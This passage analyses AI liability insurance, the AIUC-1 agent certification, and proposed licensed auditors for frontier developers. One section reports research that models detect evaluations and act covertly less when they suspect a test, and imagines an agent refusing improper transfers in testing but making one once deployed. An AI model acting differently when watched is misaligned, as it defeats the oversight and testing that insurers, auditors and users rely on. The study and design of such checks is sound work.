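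An exclusion can also discourage a business from using AI even where AI is safer. If employees would defame a rival twice as often as a chatbot, a small shop might still prefer the employees because its policy covers their mistakes. Lam defends exclusions differently, arguing that without them an insurer might refuse to sell the business a policy at all.

There is little evidence so far that exclusions have changed how companies use AI. Chubb, one of the insurers that filed exclusions, advises companies in its guide *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* to document who is responsible for AI and to check their suppliers before renewal. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. Neither the guide nor the questions show whether companies have become safer. Some advice to buyers, such as Haynes Boone's call to negotiate narrower exclusions,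 would not make AI safer even if they followed it.

Customers also have little power to demand safer products or better terms from the few companies that supply the leading models. CSIS reports that even large businesses accept contracts from these suppliers that they would refuse from others. A useful test of the exclusions would compare similar businesses in states that approved them early and states that approved them late, before and after the businesses' policies came up for renewal, but no such study seems to exist.

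Competition may limit the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that some insurers might charge for AI risks rather than exclude them, because broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell. A few insurers already sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Abraham and Sharkey expect worries about uninsurable AI to prove exaggerated. Insuraviews' presenters predict that some exclusions will be blanket, while others will restore cover for AI use that a company discloses and an auditor can check, which would give companies a standard to meet. But in July 2026, ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions, this time for AI agents.

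## The AIUC-1 audit standard and the policies tied to it

AIUC-1 is a private safety standard for AI agents, owned by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up where Trout works. A company that sells an agent can hire an auditor to check it against the standard, receive a certificate valid for a year, and buy insurance based on that certificate. The certificate is the closest equivalent in AI to a ship's class, which also began as information for insurers.

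AIUC is selling insurance to fill the gap in coverage that older policies leave. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) warns that disputes over this gap may already be forming.

### Who runs AIUC and who pays the claims

Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, was the first product and commercial employee at the AI developer Anthropic. According to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025), Brandon Wang previously founded a consumer underwriting business, and Rajiv Dattani is a former McKinsey partner who worked with insurers.

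The company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) reports that Nat Friedman's fund, NFDG, led the round and that Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, also invested. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company had raised $40 million by September 2026, though it is unclear whether that includes the first $15 million.

Other companies provide the capital behind the policies. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI security testing, cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs, prices and sells the policies, while a licensed insurer issues each one and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, and possibly a bonus when claims are low. Beazley is the only insurer the guide names. AIUC has referred only to "the world's most trusted insurers", according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting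 Company raises $15 million*.

### What the standard requires

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The 15 July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six areas. Its text accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial regulators.

| Area | Requirements | Examples | Outside tests at least every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
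| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach; keep customers' data separate | None specified |
| Security | 10 | Detect attacks; control who can change the agent | Resistance to attacks |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful advice and answers outside the agent's job | Harmful answers; answers outside its job; other risks the vendor has identified |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent false answers; restrict the actions an agent can take | False answers; unauthorised actions |
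| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs; plan for failures; name who approves changes | None specified |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction | None specified |

Only six requirements call for repeated outside testing. For the others, a vendor produces evidence such as written policies, settings, logs and the results of its own tests. An audit of this evidence can still be more thorough than a cyber insurer's questionnaire. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says auditors must review the code, configuration and logs of the product customers actually use.

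At least five of the requirements are optional, including those to send high-risk answers to a human reviewer and to give users a way to stop an agent while it is working.

The two requirements on society cover the most serious dangers, including help with biological and nuclear weapons. A vendor can meet both with test results from the developer of the underlying model, so the certificate adds little to what the developer has already reported about these dangers.

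AIUC gives the example of an agent that tries to issue an unauthorized refund. The auditor looks for a limit on the agent's transactions, a record of its actions and a setting that restricts it to approved tools. A tester then tries to make the agent break the rules. Suppose the limit is $100 a refund, and a fraudster persuades the agent to issue fifty $100 refunds overnight. The agent has never exceeded its limit, but the shop has lost $5,000, so the tester needs to try many small refunds as well as a large one. Human approval of each refund would probably stop both kinds of fraud, but AIUC treats it as a supplementary control.

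### Retests and changes of model

Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate lasts 12 months if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails a retest, so a customer cannot tell how long a vendor may keep its certificate while fixing the fault.

Most agents run on a model that another company develops and updates. When a vendor switches to a different model or makes important changes to the agent's instructions or safeguards, AIUC-1 requires the vendor to run its own tests on the agent and have a named manager approve the change. It does not require an outside test before customers start using the changed agent, so almost three months could pass before one takes place.

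The vendor must approve other material changes, and AIUC gives a 10% change in test performance as an example. A serious decline could fall below that threshold. If an agent's accuracy fell from 98% to 90%, its score would drop by about 8%, but it would make five times as many mistakes.

AIUC's recommendation for banks is stricter. It told the FSB that a bank should reassess the affected controls when the model changes, and reconsider using an agent at all if a change takes the agent beyond what the bank had approved.

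### ElevenLabs, from audit to policy

ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced on 11 February that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Businesses use its platform to run more than three million voice agents, which answer support calls, sell products and make appointments.

Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, describes the usual route to a certificate. The vendor chooses which agents to submit, normally starting with those that act most independently or handle the most sensitive data. AIUC's staff gather the vendor's policies and technical documents, identify gaps and help close them. The auditor then checks the controls and writes a report. AIUC runs the technical tests, reads the auditor's work and decides whether to issue the certificate. The process typically takes four to eight weeks.

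ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. AIUC modelled the tests on real failures, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts their own instructions into an agent's input. In its announcement, ElevenLabs says the results confirm that its agents are robust, but it does not say how many tests they failed or what it changed as a result.

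The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). For example, if a voice agent wrongly promised a caller a refund on a cancelled flight and the airline had to honour the promise, the policy might cover the cost. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the policy can also cover agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

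The limit, price, exclusions and insurer of ElevenLabs' policy do not appear to be public. Gallin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round*, reports that AIUC ties the cost and availability of cover to the audit results, but without published prices, outsiders cannot tell how much a better result saves. AIUC advertised policies covering up to $50 million at its launch, but ElevenLabs may have bought far less cover.

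These policies are for ordinary product failures. According to Neely, AIUC's pitch is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. The largest policy AIUC advertised would pay $50 million, which is a quarter of that damage and a much smaller share of the losses from a catastrophe.

ElevenLabs' certificate also cannot show that all three million agents built on its platform meet the standard, because each customer writes its own instructions and may connect the agent to its own records and payment systems. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer certified a voice agent for property enquiries in four weeks. A customer that doesn't certify its own agent should check whether ElevenLabs' policy covers that agent.

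### What AIUC would lose from a bad certificate

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, describes the certification's conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses its auditor. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. According to TBPN Digest, AIUC modelled its standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

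AIUC's founders reply that claims on certified agents would cost AIUC money. But if AIUC only earns commission, it would lose much less than the insurer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC keeps 15% of each $500,000 premium and expects a $500,000 bonus if the year's claims stay low. A new vendor applies, and its agent has a 5% chance of causing a $20 million claim, which would wipe out the bonus.

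| | AIUC | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the new policy | $75,000 | $425,000 |
| Expected cost of a claim | $25,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected result | $50,000 gain | $575,000 loss |

AIUC would profit from certifying this agent, at its insurer's expense. The calculation leaves out the insurer's power to stop backing AIUC's policies, which is probably a stronger incentive than the bonus. But the insurer might take years to work out that the certificates were too lenient, because a few large claims could be bad luck. AIUC still has more at stake than a classification society, which loses no insurance income when a ship it has approved sinks.

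Vendors can also choose their auditor, since Schellman, Sensiba and the British standards organisation BSI all offer AIUC-1 audits. A lenient auditor would help a vendor less than a lenient classification society helps a shipowner, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself.

In its submission to the FSB, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest and wrote that certificates should never replace a bank's own judgment. It also warned that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". The warning would apply to AIUC if its standard became dominant, because certified agents could all share a weakness that its tests missed.

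### What other insurers check

Munich Re, the German reinsurer, has sold insurance for AI performance since 2018. Its specialists examine how a vendor built and tested a model, estimate the chance that it will be less accurate than promised, and set the premium accordingly. Munich Re risks its own capital, so its assessors have a more direct reason to be strict than AIUC's do.

Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling AI liability policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's in 2025. It assesses a model before selling the policy, which was designed to pay if the model later performs worse than it did in that assessment. For example, if a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time when assessed and later fell to 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting claims. It might pay nothing to a customer harmed by a wrong answer while the chatbot was still 95% accurate.

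Testudo, another start-up in the Lloyd's market, insures businesses that use generative AI. It uses records of AI lawsuits to judge which of these businesses are likely to face a claim. Lawsuits are good evidence of what claims cost, but they come long after the systems involved have changed.

Some cyber insurers have added AI coverage to their existing policies. In 2024 the American insurer Coalition introduced wording confirming that its cyber policies cover security failures caused by AI, as well as payments that employees make after a deepfake deceives them. Cyber insurers mostly check a company's network and its answers to a questionnaire, so they learn little about whether its chatbot gives bad advice.

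AIUC tests the behaviour of agents more directly than a cyber insurer does. Its tests are useful to an insurer only if they help predict claims.

### Whether the tests predict losses

An AI agent may answer the same question differently each time, so testers have to estimate how often it fails, whereas a ship surveyor can measure a steel plate and expect to find the same thickness the next day.

Suppose ElevenLabs' agents had passed all 5,835 tests, and the tests were a random sample of real calls. When none of *n* independent trials fails, we can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*, which here is 3/5,835, or 0.05%. The agents could therefore still fail in about 500 of every million calls. If the tests were spread evenly across the 14 categories, each would have about 417, and the limit for any one category would be 0.7%, or about 7,000 calls in a million.

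AIUC chose difficult cases for its tests, so failures in ordinary calls could be much rarer. Attackers, however, can study an agent and change their methods until one works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tried this against 12 published defences for language models. Most of the defences had let through almost no attacks in their designers' own tests, but attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. AIUC adds scenarios to its library every quarter and, according to Mindgard, human testers typically attack the agent as well, which should help. But an agent that has passed a fixed set of attacks may still be easy for a determined person to break.

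Some tests also score agents wrongly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined a well-known test in which agents handle airline customers' requests. An agent that did nothing scored 38%, because the right response to many of the requests was to leave the booking unchanged.

An insurer could not predict its payouts from even an accurate failure rate. An agent that gets a shop's opening hours wrong 500 times may never cause a claim, while one that sends a single patient's records to a stranger could cause an expensive one. Similarly, the average thickness of the Erika's steel did not reveal its pits of corrosion.

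An insurer could test whether certification reduces claims by comparing certified agents with similar uncertified ones. Suppose 5% of uncertified agents led to a claim each year, and certification halved that. The insurer would need about 900 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. It would need more if many of them ran on the same model and tended to fail together. Careful vendors are also probably more willing to seek a certificate, and the insurer would have to account for this, a problem that also affects the British Cyber Essentials figures.

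No such comparison seems to exist, and the ElevenLabs policy was only about ten months old in December 2026. In ElevenLabs' announcement, Kvist pointed to insurers' willingness to offer cover as a sign of their confidence in certification. This is some evidence, since the insurers would lose money if they were wrong. It would be better evidence if the limits and prices were public, because an insurer with serious doubts could still sell a small policy at a high price. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly, so by the time enough claims have accumulated, they will concern agents that passed an older version.

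### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike a corroding ship, an AI model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. Given one random test and one random example of real use, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Models identified tests more accurately in transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than in transcripts of conversations.

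*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that recognising a test affected what models did. Models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user, less often when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning to add or remove such thoughts, the rate of covert actions also changed.

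This is probably a minor problem for most of the losses that AIUC's policies cover. A voice agent that invents a refund policy usually does so because it lacks the right information, and it would lack that information in a test too. The problem is more serious for agents with wide freedom to act, especially if they can tell a simulated payment system from a real one. Such an agent might refuse every improper transfer in the simulation and then make one after a customer deploys it.

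An auditor could check this by taking a random sample of an agent's past calls, counting the failures and comparing the result with the test scores. AIUC told the FSB that banks should rely on records of what an agent did, because a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached a decision. AIUC-1 requires vendors to keep such records, but regular monitoring of an agent's answers for each type of risk is optional.

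## Licensed private auditors for AI developers

No law requires a company to hold an AIUC-1 certificate, and no government agency checks how strictly AIUC awards them. Some American lawmakers want a stricter arrangement for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under their proposals, the government would decide how safe the models must be and license private bodies to check them, and each developer would hire one. Most bills call these bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs).

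Supporters argue that officials understand the models less well than developers do, and that detailed rules quickly go out of date. They also distrust what developers report about themselves. The *Washington Examiner* article "The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate", by an author from Fathom, argues that the public knows little beyond what developers choose to disclose. Fathom has drafted model legislation for independent verification organizations (IVOs).

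### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call the idea a regulatory market. They first described it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Anthropic is one of the companies that such auditors would check.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a system in which government first sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. Government keeps measuring the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

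Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how much safety they deliver, since each must achieve the same outcome to keep its licence. Profit would give these regulators a reason to invent better tests, such as software that searches a car fleet's driving data for signs of danger. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers would have the incentives or support to do this.

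One proposal applies licensed private auditing to the danger that someone might use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. Government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license only companies whose tests justify "high confidence" that even a skilled attacker could not get the developer's model to help. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise that standard as attacks improved.

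High confidence is much harder to measure than an accident rate. Cars crash often enough for officials to notice if one regulator's clients crash twice as often as another's, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a lenient auditor and a strict auditor have three clients each, and each client has a yearly chance of causing a catastrophe of 2% under the lenient auditor and 1% under the strict one. The lenient auditor's clients would cause a catastrophe about once every 17 years on average, and the strict auditor's about once every 33. Government could not wait that long to compare results, so it would have to judge both auditors by their methods.

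A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, which would spare a developer dealing with a separate inspector in each. Classification societies already do this for ships by working for many flag states. Hadfield and Clark expect each country to keep control by licensing only the regulators it trusts. But they recognise that a company might lobby a country to accept the regulator the company already uses, and small countries that wanted the company's business might find it hard to refuse.

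### Protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the scheme voluntary. Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, which would write their own safety standards and audit their clients once a year. As a reward for joining, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models. They would still be liable for their own accidents, such as a model that escapes during a test and defrauds people, and would lose the protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

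Ball compares frontier AI to the telephone network, since victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Without similar protection for AI developers, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first safety standards through individual lawsuits. Ball thinks a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects to rewarding certification with protection from liability. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he argues that a liable developer has a reason to take any precaution worth its cost, while a protected developer has a reason to take only those that earn the protection. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that customers will use a model to do $50 million of damage, and a filter costing $1 million a year would halve that chance. A liable developer would save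 $2.5 million a year in expected damages by installing it. A certified developer would save nothing, so it would probably install the filter only if its auditor required it. Its liability insurer would have no reason to ask for the filter either.

Ball also considers weaker forms of protection. One would apply only to smaller harms, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage, which would not change the developer's incentive to install the filter. Another would have courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but let victims try to prove otherwise. The developer would then have some reason to install the filter, but Ball expects that fewer companies would join.

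### The state laws

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from tort lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session, though Weil expects similar ones to return. Virginia has only directed a state commission to study independent verification organisations (IVOs).

Section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Companies can decide whether to take part. Each IVO proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and then signs an agreement with the state's Department of Consumer Protection. Hadfield and Clark, by contrast, wanted elected governments to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

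A company that passes can use the result as evidence if somebody sues it over the kind of injury or property damage the IVO checked for. Under a negligence rule, the result could help show that the company took reasonable care, but it would not guarantee a win. The company cannot use the result against the attorney general or a state agency. The Act does not specify who pays the IVO or which records it can see, so a company could withhold records from one IVO and look for another that did not ask for them.

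The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028. By then it will know how many companies have joined, but eighteen months is probably too short to find out whether verified models cause less harm.

Illinois has the only American law that requires outside audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. It can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The fine for breaking the law is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

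The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer has met the law's requirements for its safety framework, which the developer writes itself. If a developer promised in its framework to test once a year whether a model could help with biological weapons, it could pass by running that test, even if it changed the model every month.

The state would also struggle to spot a lenient auditor. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, but can redact it first, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version. Even if Illinois did identify a lenient auditor, it could not revoke the auditor's licence, because it does not license these auditors.

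### The FRONTIER Act

A bipartisan bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give auditors a harder job. Its IVOs would judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough, as well as whether the developer follows them. This part covers companies that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, probably only a handful. Smaller frontier developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois.

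A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier draft from June, which gave the job to the head of the Commerce Department's existing AI standards centre.

| | Who hires the auditor | What the auditor can see | What a pass earns | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut pilot | Any company that wants to take part | Not specified | Evidence for use in some private lawsuits | Commissioner of Consumer Protection |
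| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Whatever it reasonably needs, unredacted | Compliance with the law | Nobody, as there is no licence |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | Whatever it reasonably needs, unredacted | Compliance with the law | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

An IVO would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hide a bad one. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the IVO would then have a week to judge whether that was enough. If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

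The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several dangers, such as a model helping make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A developer passes if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh this risk.

That test could be easy to pass. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. The model would pass if the IVO compared the two figures. It would pass even without a $100 million precaution that would halve the risk and save $5 billion in expected losses. The Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements by regulation. Some in the industry already think the auditing goes too far. The Washington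 Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill entered the House on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in September. If it passes, the Illinois audits may never begin. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the Illinois law among those the bill aims to override. Connecticut's pilot might survive because it requires nothing of developers.

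### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Weil's main objection is that developers would choose and pay the IVOs. An IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that compares several IVOs will find the lenient one. Weil thinks competition would therefore lower standards, as it did when companies selling securities shopped among credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

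Defenders of IVOs reply that government can revoke the licence of an auditor that is too lenient. Whether that threat works depends on how many clients the auditor has. Suppose an IVO expects to earn $50 million from each client over the next five years, and one client threatens to leave unless the IVO drops a finding. If the IVO has no other clients, refusing would cost it as much as losing its licence, so it has little to lose by giving in. With four clients, refusing would cost $50 million and losing its licence would cost $200 million, so refusing would be better if the chance of getting caught were above 25%. The FRONTIER Act covers so few companies that most IVOs might have only one or two clients. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that competition between private regulators is hard to sustain where only two or three companies develop a type of AI.

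Ball would discourage auditor shopping by making an auditor's clients bear the consequences of one another's failures. If a poorly supervised developer caused a major harm and its auditor lost its licence, all the auditor's other clients would lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would therefore avoid an auditor with a reputation for leniency. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, meant for serious misconduct. Officials might hesitate to use it if one auditor had certified most of the industry.

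Hadfield and Clark add that private regulators would have a reason to expose rivals that cheat. They also point out that a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies. The first argument applies to frontier AI, but the second does not, because there might be about as many IVOs as developers.

Weil replies that government would need experts who could challenge an IVO's technical judgments and were independent enough to resist powerful companies, and that a government with such experts would have much less reason to hire private auditors. Hadfield and Clark partly agree. They write that governments would still need their own technical staff, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning. Regulators had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and government oversight was badly underfunded.

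Weil's reply is probably too strong, because checking an auditor's work takes less effort than doing the audits. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings. If a second IVO examined the same model and found serious faults that the first had missed, officials would have good evidence that the first was lenient or incompetent. They would still need enough expertise to tell which IVO was right, but they could check a sample of models instead of monitoring every developer all year.

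Supervising IVOs would also require money. The bill charges developers a fee to fund a public register, but its section on IVOs includes no fee for supervision. Connecticut's department has to run its pilot "within available appropriations".

The bill's rules on revoking licences give IVOs some protection against pressure from clients. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that dropped a finding to please a client would lose this defence.

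But the section on IVOs doesn't stop a developer from switching to another IVO after an unwelcome report. It also doesn't require the old IVO to hand over its records to the new one, although the European Union requires this of classification societies. The Under Secretary would at least have the old report, and could require the handover by regulation.

The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue, even if the IVO had deliberately ignored the danger. Hadfield and Clark blame the failure of the credit-rating agencies partly on similar protection from liability and partly on a lack of government oversight. The bill does provide for government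 oversight of IVOs.

Without the protection, a small testing company might refuse to audit frontier developers because it could not pay for a catastrophe. The House of Lords had a similar worry about ship surveyors in the Nicholas H case. But an IVO that nobody can sue has little need for liability insurance, so no insurer would stand to lose money if its audits were poor.

### Underwriters Laboratories and the crash testers

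Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. People trust the mark even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil answers that UL earned this trust when it was backed by fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. It began with their backing in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Lloyd's Register similarly moved from underwriters' money to shipowners' fees.

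Weil thinks UL has stayed strict because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it would hurt. They want safe products, so manufacturers want a credible test. Frontier AI is different because many of the potential victims are not customers. If a rogue model attacked a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital might never have bought anything from the developer.

This explanation is only partly convincing. A fire in one flat can spread to neighbouring flats, and few shoppers know how strictly a laboratory tests its kettles. Electrical faults are also common, which probably matters. If products with the UL mark kept catching fire, customers, shops and fire insurers would notice within a few years. An IVO could be too lenient about catastrophic risks for much longer before anyone found out. UL's success is therefore better evidence for private audits of everyday AI failures,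 such as a chatbot's false answers, than for audits of the dangers the FRONTIER Act covers.

Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars. This avoids the conflict of interest, because a manufacturer that dislikes its rating cannot take its business elsewhere. The IIHS also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who do not choose the car. Weil attributes this to compulsory liability insurance, which makes insurers pay for injuries drivers cause to others.

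CSIS credits the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) with shaping car design for decades through its ratings. That does not show how much the ratings reduced deaths and injuries, which also depend on roads, driving laws and medical care. The IIHS opened only in 1959, 32 years after Massachusetts became the first state to require car insurance.

Car insurers also have an easier job because they receive enough claims to check whether cars with good ratings cause fewer injuries, and because a tester can buy a car and crash it. Some of the most serious AI risks arise while a developer is still training a model or using it internally, when outsiders cannot test it without the company's cooperation. An institute funded by insurers would need a legal right to inspect developers, like the one the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs.

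Weil would have insurers do the auditors' job by requiring developers to carry liability insurance, but concedes that for the most extreme catastrophes an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. CSIS would keep insurers and auditors separate and have governments license IVOs, so that insurers can find out which models their customers use and whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. At least for common accidents, insurers could then compare insurance claims across IVOs and stop trusting those whose clients had unexpectedly high losses. Insurers would have more influence if they chose and paid the IVOs, as fire insurers once supported UL, but the FRONTIER Act lets developers choose.

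## Compulsory catastrophe insurance for frontier AI developers

The compulsory insurance Weil proposes would have to be much larger than anything frontier developers seem to hold now. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon, though the figure may have changed since. CSIS contrasts that cover with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers.

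Developers also have ordinary business policies. According to Trout, errors and omissions insurance might pay if an AI agent gave wrong information, and general liability insurance might pay if AI in a physical product injured someone. In 2025 brokers expected these policies to cover most of the AI losses that had occurred by then. But the policies almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure such as the power grid. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. If one mistake led to fifty lawsuits, a limit of $5 million per claim would usually apply to all fifty together.

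Some technology companies insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. Microsoft, Meta and Google have done this for some of their online risks since the 2010s, and CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored it. Unless a captive buys reinsurance, it only moves the developer's money into a subsidiary. This adds no money to compensate victims and gives no outsider a reason to check the developer's precautions.

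Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A judgment-proof developer has little reason to close this gap in cover voluntarily.

### The liability behind a policy

A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes, so a compulsory policy does not compensate victims who would lose in court. In the United States, someone harmed by AI usually has to prove negligence or a defective product under state law, and no court has yet applied these rules to an AI catastrophe. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

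Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the provision, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The provision does not make developers strictly liable, so a victim still has to show that the developer broke some other rule, for instance by taking too little care.

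The European Union has done more for individuals. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes producers strictly liable for defective products, including software. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how it also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. But businesses cannot use the directive to recover their own losses, and it might not apply to a model that escapes during testing, before the developer has put it on the market. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped victims in other kinds of cases, but the EU never adopted it.

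Harm that crosses borders is even harder to address. Tran gives the example of a company in south-east Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local courts can probably hold the local company liable, but it is unclear whether they could hold the American one liable too. If they could not, a compulsory policy bought in the United States might pay nothing to patients in Asia.

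Trout would make developers strictly liable for a narrow class of catastrophes, up to a limit. Victims could sue only the developer, not the businesses using its model. Insurers could then use their capital to back a few large policies instead of thousands of small ones. But businesses using the model, such as power companies, would have less reason to use it carefully. Trout assumes that developers can prevent such accidents more cheaply than their customers can, and leaves others to defend that assumption.

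### How much money has to be at stake

Even if the law is clear, a developer cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer has $20 billion and a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion catastrophe, and a precaution costing $50 million a year would halve that chance. The expected loss to society would fall from $500 million a year to $250 million, so the precaution is worth five times its cost. But the developer's own expected loss would fall by only $10 million a year (0.05% of $20 billion), so it would not take the precaution.

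Suppose the law makes the developer buy a $2 billion policy, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. The premium would be $2 million a year without the precaution and $1 million with it. Taking the precaution would then save the developer $11 million instead of $10 million, still far less than $50 million.

| Money at stake in a catastrophe | Yearly saving from the precaution | Worth $50 million a year? |
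|---|---|---|
| Developer's own $20 billion | $10 million | No |
| The same, plus a $2 billion policy | $11 million | No |
| The same, plus $20 billion of insurance | $20 million | No |
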